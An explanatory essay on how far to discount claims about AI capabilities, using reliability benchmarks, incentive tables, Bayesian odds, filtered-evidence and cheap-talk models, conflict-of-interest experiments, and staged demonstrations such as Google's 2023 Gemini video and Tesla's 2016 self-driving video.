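# Persuasion in claims about AI capabilities, and how far to discount them

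## What is a claim about AI capability, and who makes such claims?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a kind of task, under stated or unstated conditions. Developers, the companies that build AI models, make such claims when they release a model or raise money. Rivals, academics, journalists, campaigners and professional testers make them too, and many of their claims are about what a system cannot do. Few of the ministers, buyers and voters who act on these claims can rerun the tests behind them. They have to judge a claim by who made it, how the evidence was produced and what details were lost before the claim reached them.

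A developer might announce, "Our agent does a week of engineering work." An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The claim could be true of very different products. The week's work might be a self-contained programming exercise with an automatic check at the end, or a week of an engineer's actual job, which involves consulting colleagues and dealing with a customer's changing requirements. The agent may have succeeded on the first attempt or the fortieth, with or without a person stepping in when it got stuck. The computing could have cost forty dollars or forty thousand. Without a success rate, readers also can't tell whether the agent finishes such work nine times in ten or one time in ten.

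Real announcements usually give more than this. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it, measured it and judged the result itself. That is a fair objection to OpenAI's assessment, but the document does state the conditions behind the word "intern".

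### Four claims that sound alike

On the most modest reading, the invented announcement means that the agent did a week's work once. That can matter a good deal (one correct proof settles a theorem), but it is far from doing the work reliably. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. Over ten attempts, it has about a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5¹⁰) and about a 0.1% chance of succeeding every time (0.5¹⁰).

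Real agents are less extreme, because they nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others, but the gap is still large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer and runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In ten runs per task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%.

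A developer who quoted the 78% as a measure of dependable performance would be overclaiming, which means stating more capability than the evidence supports. A critic who quoted the 36% to show that the agent cannot do the other tasks would be underclaiming, which means stating less. Both terms apply whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

Some of the unreliability came from the instructions. When the researchers rewrote them to spell out what the scoring script would check, the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. Clearer instructions are one form of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training used to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while very extensive elicitation can make it look stronger than an ordinary customer will find it.

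The distinction still holds for newer models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. They measure reliability separately from accuracy, for instance by checking whether an agent behaves the same way on a rerun, handles tool failures and predicts its own errors.

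A claim about ordinary use goes further than a claim about test results, because real work is messier than a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what a professional who knows the project could do in that time.

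Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the difference by comparing horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At the stricter 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very uncertain, because Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into horizons instead of using direct measurements, and because some requests from real staff may be impossible for anyone. But only a very large error could account for a gap of that size.

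The claim that a system is better than earlier ones is often the best supported. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Stronger human testers may also have taken the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. So a company may have excellent evidence that its agent is better than last year's, but much weaker evidence that it can complete tasks that take a person a week.

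### Who makes the claims, and what they gain

| Source | Gains when AI looks strong | Gains when AI looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Capital, customers, recruits, a hearing when governments write rules | Fewer safety duties, less scrutiny |
| Partners and investors | More valuable holdings, more sales of chips and computing | A lower price, for those who have yet to buy |
| Rivals | Money for catching up | Customers who doubt the leader |
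| Academic critics | Funding for a fashionable subject | Readers and standing for a sceptical position |
| Journalists | Striking stories | Stories of failure |
| Safety organisations | Urgency, donations, political attention | Little |
| Evaluators | Demand for their tests | Goodwill from a developer that wants a mild result |

A developer can have reasons to play up a model's capability to one audience and play it down to another. OpenAI's safety policy ties restrictions to capability. In August 2026, preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability led the company to confine the model to more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing given to that class of model fell by a further 59% in the following week, though other models used most of what was freed. If a law attached duties to the same finding, the company would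 gain by telling investors that its model finds software flaws better than any rival's, and by telling the regulator that the evidence of dangerous skill was inconclusive. The two statements might both be true, since one compares models and the other concerns a threshold. In the actual case, OpenAI acted on the preliminary evidence and published the effect on its training work.

The incentive to sound strong is the better documented of the two. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes a funding system that rewards researchers for exaggerating the speed and novelty of their work, and recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to help its marketing. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, adds that investment on the present scale depends on hype and then produces more of it.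 Developers also have a stake in how AI is regulated. OpenAI already publishes measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, and it wants governments to require every company to track this. Such a rule would cost OpenAI less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

People who dispute developers' claims also have interests. After the security firm AISLE played down Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, a commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* pointed out that AISLE's business depends on the software around a model mattering more than the model. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a careful test in which agents with thousands of dollars of computing credit tackled the research questions of two unpublished papers. But two papers is a small sample, and the newsletter argues for the view in its name, that AI is a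 normal technology. Academics don't all lean towards doubt either, and Thais notes that many leading ones take money from technology companies.

Safety organisations mostly gain when AI looks powerful, because they exist to address its dangers. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, reports the view that talk of existential risk is another form of AI hype.

Evaluators are in the most awkward position. An independent evaluation is a test designed, run and reported by a body that does not gain from the result. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, risks and tests, is not independent. Much of the most informative testing falls between the two, because outsiders need the developer's permission for inside access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) acknowledges that when METR assessed GPT-5, its confidence that the measurements were not misleading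 came partly from OpenAI's answers to a checklist. In November 2026 METR drew on access to Anthropic to estimate that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the finding very seriously but complains that Anthropic redacted part of METR's report, which let the company under study decide how much of the analysis the public could check.

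### From the test to the headline

A claim about AI capability can become distorted at four stages: testing, selecting the results, presenting them and retelling the claim. OpenAI's claim about its research agents went through all four.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them, so a lenient classifier would inflate every later figure. Careful testers' figures can also come out high or low without any cheating. In January, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate of a 4-hour-49-minute horizon for the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. In March, METR (2026) added that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

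OpenAI then selected which sessions to include in its graph of success rates, leaving out every session whose outcome was uncertain. The company states this openly, and the choice is defensible, but it can affect the reported rate. In an invented example, if 40 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear, the graph will show 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

At the presentation stage, the results were given a job title, "research intern". The title suggests a junior colleague who picks up the unwritten parts of the work, but as defined it means much less. A cost comparison can mislead in the same way. OpenAI found in 2025 that the best models did a set of professional tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than human experts. That ratio is much easier to remember than OpenAI's own caveat, reported by Fortune (2025), that the comparison ignores human oversight,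 repeated attempts and the labour of fitting the output into a real workplace.

Finally, news outlets retell the claims. In November, OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) covered it for the news site TechRadar in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and the article circulated with several descriptions that gave readers different impressions of the results. One leads with agents finishing 46% of "multi-hour" research tasks without human help. Another specifies that the tasks take two to four hours and adds that humans remain central. A third mentions that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks of one type, and a fourth gives only the cost, up to $23,000 a day.

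METR's results have been reported less accurately. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a doubling in the length of tasks as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months, which is a different quantity, if it is a quantity at all. After METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), Faisal (2026) wrote an article headlined "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". The headline also mentions the models' weakness at judgment, but the article opens without a success rate. This is very close to the invented announcement, although no developer wrote it.

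### What "AI hype" means

People often call a suspect capability claim "hype", but published definitions disagree about what is wrong with such a claim. Some writers define hype as false claims. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* describes it as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts a similar definition from Placani, "misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Thais sets a stricter test, under which any performance claim without proper empirical or theoretical support is hype, even if it is true.

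CDL Geneseo's definition of hype, which follows the critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, includes ignoring or playing down the costs. By that definition, the invented announcement would be hype because it leaves them out, even if the agent performs perfectly. A conference abstract from STS Italia (2025) links hype to talk that puts persuasion before accuracy, though such talk may be right by luck. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats hype as overpromising about the future and grants that it sometimes leads to breakthroughs.

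Two people can agree on every fact about an announcement and still disagree about whether it is hype. Overclaiming is a narrower charge, that a statement goes beyond the evidence for it, and you can judge that without knowing anyone's motives.

People tend to read too much into a company's motives. A company wants to announce an excellent agent whether or not it has one, so we can't use the incentive to judge whether the claim is true. The incentive does make the announcement weaker evidence, especially if the company could easily have made the same claim without such an agent. But a listener who discounts the announcement entirely is left with what she believed before, and she would need separate evidence to disbelieve the claim. *Beyond the AI hype*, a Centre for Future Generations briefing for policymakers, finds some scepticism about AI warranted but many of the dismissive arguments too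 quick.

Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, when he had commercial reasons to say so. The cars' performance was evidence against the claim, and Thais notes that he repeatedly had to qualify such claims. OpenAI had commercial reasons in 2025 to publish a comparison that its own model would win, but the one it published ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-5 second, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Across 220 blind-tested tasks, graders rated Claude's work as good as or better than a human expert's 47.6% of the time.

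## How far should a claim from an interested source move a belief?

A company will rarely publish a ranking with a competitor in first place unless the competitor really is ahead, but it may well praise its own product either way. OpenAI's comparison therefore deserves more trust than an ordinary launch announcement. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that describes how evidence should change a belief, lets a reader work out how much more. In its odds form, the rule is:

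odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's new agent can handle a hospital's billing. As odds, that is 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The developer then announces that the agent can do it. She guesses there was a 90% chance of this announcement if the agent can do the job and a 60% chance if it can't, because investors are waiting and a few good runs can mislead the engineers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying her odds by this raises them to about 0.64, or a probability of about 39%.

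An independent test would move her much further. If a capable agent would pass with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.1, a pass has a ratio of 9 and takes her from 30% to about 79%. A capable agent was just as likely to lead to the announcement, so the two differ only in how often they would occur without the capability. If she has both, she can multiply the ratios to get 13.5 and a belief of about 85%, but only if the two are independent. Ten articles that repeat one press release are not independent, so they count as one piece of evidence.

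Suppose instead that the developer goes ahead with its launch but never mentions billing. On the same guesses, it would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the agent could do the work and 0.4 if it couldn't. The ratio is 0.25, and her belief falls to about 10%. Silence lowers her belief by 20 points, while the announcement would raise it by 9, because she already thought the announcement was 69% likely. The two results, weighted by their probabilities, average to the 30% she started with. If she can predict that a launch will leave her more convinced on average, she isn't discounting enough.

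By the end of the 1990s, stock analysts had come to recommend "Buy" so much more often than "Sell" that an investor could learn very little from another "Buy" but a good deal from a "Sell". *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites a count in which "Buy" recommendations outnumbered "Sell" by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it "Buy" or "Strong Buy".

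To discount a claim is to let it move a belief less because of how the claim was produced and selected. If the developer would make the announcement just as often without the capability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the minister should stay at 30%. She should go below 30% only if the announcement is more likely when the capability is missing, which might be true of a company that has nothing to sell and is about to run out of money.

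The same arithmetic explains why a statement against the speaker's interest can be strong evidence. Suppose a company would rank a competitor first with probability 0.3 if the competitor were ahead and 0.02 if it weren't. The company would usually keep quiet even if the competitor were ahead, but it would be 15 times as likely to rank the competitor first in that case. That ratio is enough to move a belief that the competitor is ahead from 30% to about 87%.

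### True facts that someone has chosen

Developers usually support an announcement with particulars, such as a recorded run or a satisfied customer. These may all be true and still mislead. Filtered evidence is true evidence chosen by someone who could have shown other evidence. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer isn't allowed to lie but can leave things out. He truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp and that blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. If the buyer simply adds up the signs he mentions, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything.

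She should instead ask how likely this speaker was to report this fact. The text on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's essays, illustrates the point with a coin. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. According to the essay, the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Working it out for three possible rules gives very different answers:

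| How the speaker chose what to report | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed | 8 | 89% |
| Would report any three heads, as long as there were at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head there was | 1/16 | 6% |

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and tells a listener that three flips came up heads. What the listener can learn about the coin depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing the coin, the report is some evidence that the coin favours heads. If the speaker picked out three heads afterwards, the report is nearly worthless, because a coin that lands tails two-thirds of the time still gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. If the speaker reported every head, the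 listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Similarly, a video of an agent completing three tasks could show tasks chosen in advance, a selection of the agent's successes, or all of its successes. A developer can make the video much stronger evidence by publishing the list of tasks before running them.

A viewer who doesn't know how a seller chose what to show can still compare it with what a competent seller would have shown. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called g suggests asking whether the arguer's case is better or worse than you would expect if the evidence were evenly balanced, and raising or lowering your belief accordingly. Yudkowsky adds that belief should rise as the arguer keeps producing points, then drop when he stops, because he evidently has no more. If a developer with a large budget advertises an agent that does a week's work but shows it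 booking a restaurant, the weak demonstration is evidence against the claim. It is weaker evidence if the developer has another reason to hold back, such as security.

Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss every unwelcome argument. Evidence selected by a clever arguer, such as the blue stamp, is still evidence. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably already heard the best arguments for her own side, so she can't assume that the other side's selective case hides new facts in her favour. Hearing only one side of an unfamiliar question is much more dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers with opposite aims are almost as good as one curious inquirer, at least when there are only two boxes. This works less well for AI when only the developer can run a system, because rivals and critics can't demonstrate its failures.

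### Claims that cost nothing, and results that nobody has to publish

Economists have worked out what a listener can learn when she knows the speaker's interests and the speaker knows that she does. Much depends on what the speaker can do. In cheap talk, the speaker can say anything without direct penalty, and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that the speaker then in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

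Suppose an agent's true success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with all values equally likely, and its developer wants customers to believe a figure 10 points too high, because a larger exaggeration would bring complaints. Customers who know this will subtract 10 points from any exact figure, so the developer will add 20, customers will subtract 20, and soon the figures will be uninformative. But the developer can still credibly say whether the rate is "below 30%" or "above 30%". Customers will then estimate 15% or 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose agent succeeds 30% of the time would like them to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either message. With a weaker agent it prefers to say "below 30%", and with a stronger one "above 30%". If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, customers could learn nothing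 from any message.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) show that a speaker can reveal everything when speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, but that neither gains more from talk than from babbling when their interests are directly opposed. A developer that benefits whenever people think more highly of its agent, whatever the truth, also can't convey anything by cheap talk, because the maker of the worst agent would make the same claims as the maker of the best. Most real announcements are somewhat more informative, because customers eventually try the product and a developer caught exaggerating suffers for it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty as one end of a range. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

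Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, analysed speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Competition for customers' trust can lead such speakers to disclose their results without being forced to. Suppose every developer has run the same test, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If customers assumed that a developer who published nothing had scored 50, the average, every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the very lowest scorer had nothing to gain from publishing.

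For this to work, customers must know that the test took place, publishing must be cheap, and customers must treat silence with suspicion. Outsiders seldom know every test a developer has run. Suppose that half of all developers never ran the test, that this has nothing to do with how good their agents are, and that customers can't tell which developers those are. A developer with a score below about 41 then does better by staying silent, because a customer who reasons perfectly will estimate a silent developer's score at about 41. She can't treat silence as proof of failure, so the developer with a score of 5 can hide it by not publishing.

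### Costly signals, and tests that the seller designs

A costly signal is an act that would be too costly to perform if the claim behind it were false. In Spence's classic 1973 model, workers use education to show employers their ability. As Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe it in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the model assumes that education costs less for people with more ability. If the difference is big enough, only able people find education worthwhile, so employers can rely on the diploma even if the courses taught nothing useful.

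An AI developer might offer to compensate customers for every job its agent gets wrong. Suppose the guarantee would cost $5 million if the agent works and $80 million if it doesn't, and being believed is worth $50 million in sales. Only a developer with a working agent would make the offer. But if being believed were worth $100 million, perhaps because investors would pay before the first customer complained, developers would make the offer whether or not their agents worked, so customers could learn nothing from it. A lavish launch party is also a poor signal, because it costs the same whether or not the agent works.

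Even a good signal shows only what the developer believes, and a developer that has fooled itself will offer the guarantee in good faith. The minister in the earlier example included that possibility in her 0.6.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker designs the test. A prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. Over many such cases, she would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict the 30% who are guilty if the investigation were perfect.

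The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less accurate investigation. He designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. It incriminates 30% + (3/7 × 70%) = 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty. The judge's belief after an incriminating result is exactly 50%, so she convicts everyone it incriminates. The prosecutor has chosen a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which under Bayes' rule is just enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. The judge reasons correctly and the prosecutor conceals nothing, but she reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

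A developer could do the same by choosing a test that every capable agent passes and many incapable ones pass too. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the speaker can't hide the result. They argue that this is roughly true in some settings, such as drug trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone. The assumption fits an AI developer poorly if the developer can run a dozen tests in private and report only one.

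The model is still useful there because it puts a ceiling on how often a speaker can persuade a listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the speaker gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication, including cheap talk and selective disclosure. No developer can get a perfectly rational listener with these beliefs and this threshold to say yes more than 60% of the time. A stricter listener is harder to exploit. If she says yes only when she is at least 90% confident, the ceiling falls to a third, and the developer has to offer a test that fewer than 5% of incapable agents would pass.

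### Do people discount enough?

All these models assume listeners who reason correctly, and real listeners often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information and receivers had to act on what they heard. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so withholding worked and unravelling was incomplete. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and the more they expected to gain from withholding, the more they withheld.

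Telling people about a conflict of interest may not solve the problem either. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) concluded that people don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. In the experiment, as Cain's dissertation describes it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and only some of their estimators learned this.

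| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, estimator not told | Adviser gains from high estimates, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

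The warning widened the gap between suggestion and estimate by about $2.50, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. Cain proposes that they may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, and that they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Developers could respond to public scepticism in the same way, because a developer that expects everyone to halve its claims has a reason to double them.

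The evidence about the estimators is weaker than the evidence about the advisers. The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant, but the increase in their discounting was not, and the fall in their pay was of borderline significance. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average. The warned estimators' guesses averaged $18.14, which was almost exactly right, but their errors were large because individual guesses varied so widely. They discounted too little only in comparison with unbiased advisers' estimates of what the jars were worth.

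Cain tried to fix these problems in a second study, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. This time the warned estimators discounted significantly more, and discounting tended to make their estimates more accurate, but the disclosure had also made the advice they received worse.

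A listener can also fail to discount a number even when she knows it is meant to manipulate her. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high. Students still gave higher answers after seeing high figures and lower answers after seeing low ones, and none of the warnings had a significant effect. Someone who hears that AI is "100 times cheaper" than an expert and tries to allow for exaggeration may well start from 100 and adjust too little.

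Other research finds that people respond more strongly to conflicts of interest. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that a disclosed conflict reduced readers' trust in economics papers by 30% on average. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how biased such papers are. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes a "burden of disclosure" effect that lowers trust, though people who trust the advice less may still follow it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and argue that disclosure has worked best in those that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Disclosure is less likely to work when a developer believes its own exaggerations, which is probably more common than deliberate lying.

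None of these experiments used claims about AI, and readers of AI news differ from students guessing at coins. Some readers already dismiss anything a developer says, which is the opposite error of updating too little. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that a line at the bottom of an announcement ("the company sells this product") will lead readers to discount its claims by the right amount.

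### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The minister's figures of 0.9 and 0.6 were guesses, so a sceptic could reasonably say that using Bayes' rule only made her hunch look like a calculation. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* raises this difficulty about the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens an empty door and lets the contestant switch to another. Whether the contestant should switch depends on the host's rule for opening doors, but the commenter objects that people can know they should take the host's motives into account and still be unable to do so.

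The objection is right about exact figures. Nobody should defend 39% against 41%. But the minister doesn't need exact figures to compare one kind of evidence with another. She can give each probability a generous range and see what survives. The ranges below are invented, and all start from a belief of 30%:

| Evidence | Probability if the capability is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
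|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1 to 2.4 | 30% to 50% |
| Developer's silence | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.08 to 1 | 3% to 30% |
| Pass on a test the developer paid for and helped design | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.3 to 4.8 | 36% to 67% |
| Pass on an independent test | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 3.5 to 19 | 60% to 89% |

Even the weakest independent test in this table should move a belief more than the strongest announcement. That ranking doesn't depend on the 30% starting point either. An optimist who starts at 60% and a sceptic who starts at 10% will end up with different beliefs, but they can agree on which evidence should move them more. If they disagree about a ratio, they are disagreeing about how often the developer would have said the same thing without the capability. Robin Hanson, an economist who commented on Yudkowsky's essay,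 asked what filters are typical of doctors, lawyers and other groups. AI developers' past claims could help answer that question about them.

Even with ranges, a listener can choose ratios to suit herself, giving a company she dislikes a ratio of 1 and a critic she admires a ratio of 5. It helps to write down the ratio before seeing the result, or to ask whether she would use the same one if the claim went the other way. The range for a test the developer paid for overlaps with the ranges for the announcement and the independent test, so she can't tell from the table how it compares with either. She would have to find out who chose the tasks and whether the developer could have kept a failure quiet.

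## What does a demonstration show?

A demonstration shows a system doing a task, live or on video. Viewers usually can't tell who chose the task or how many attempts failed first, yet demonstrations can sway even people who know this. A TechCrunch reporter who called a December 2023 Google video fake admitted in the same article that it had weakened their doubts about the company.

Part of the reason may be that a demonstration is easy to follow. To understand a table of scores, a reader has to know what the tasks were and what counts as a good score, but anyone can see that a robot has poured a drink. However, a table normally includes the failures, while someone who has watched one success has to guess how often the system fails and what else it can do.

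### What viewers infer from one success

When a person shows one skill, we can usually guess correctly at others. Someone who can do a backflip can almost certainly open a door. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* quotes Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, warning that viewers apply the same reasoning to machines. They see a humanoid robot dance and assume that it can do everything a human dancer can. They are less likely to assume this of a robot arm making the same moves.

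Dancing is easier for a robot than most housework. One robotics executive told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that in dancing "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a pillow and a glass of water behave differently when a robot picks them up. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two roboticists whether their best-known robots could manage any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst, and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved. Hurst's company makes one of those robots, so Hurst's answer deserves more weight than Hurst's complaint that other startups exploit viewers' assumptions to raise money.

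*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a chatbot's answers. Each participant estimated how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. They did change them when the two questions seemed to need related skills, and in those cases a model can surprise them. For example, people who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that a model would get a piece of plain arithmetic right, but Llama-2 got the first right and the second wrong.

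The researchers then trained a program to predict these judgments and compared the predictions with the actual performance of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched people's expectations best when a wrong answer did no more harm than a missed opportunity. It matched them worst when mistakes were so harmful that a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on it. The gap in the second case was small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the closest match, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old. Still, the result suggests that a better system can be harder to judge from a sample because its good answers lead people to trust it with questions it will get wrong.

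Failures can mislead people too. The program predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A viewer who sees a robot fall over may dismiss abilities unrelated to the fall.

### Edited time and edited prompts

In Google's 2023 video, a hand silently makes a few gestures and the Gemini model quickly recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's blog post on the making of the video, reports that staff instead gave the model still photographs and typed questions. When they showed it the fist alone, it described a person knocking on a door. It named the game after they showed it all three gestures together and gave it the hint, "Hint: it's a game."

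The video also showed Gemini following a ball hidden under one of three cups. According to Chen, staff first explained the game and gave the model two worked examples, and it sometimes lost track when someone swapped two empty cups.

A notice in the video disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but viewers had to expand the video's description and follow a link to learn about the hints. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that the company defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Gemini probably produced those responses, but answering a hinted question about three photographs is a different capability from following a live scene. Chen's post is much better evidence than the video because Chen includes the hints and admits some failures.

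The AI critic Gary Marcus didn't watch Google's Gemini demo video to the end. He argues in *The truth about Google's amazing new demo* that the video is almost never the true story, and recalls that the Rubik's cube solved by OpenAI's robot turned out to be fitted with sensors. That was a good reason to distrust the video as a record of what Gemini could do in 2023, but a poor guide to what would come next. Google's *Gemini Multimodal Prompting*, a guide to later versions, lists models that accept about 45 minutes of video with sound, and a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes real-time conversation with Gemini.

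### Prepared routes and repeated takes

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving through California streets. It opened with the claim that the car was driving itself and that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the car followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping, according to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*. Drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what Tesla could build, not what customers could get in 2016.

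Elon Musk's emails from the time are consistent with this. According to Carscoops, he told staff that it was fine to "hardcode some of it" and that he would present the video as what the car *would* be able to do. But the opening text was in the present tense, and The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2023) reports that he dictated it.

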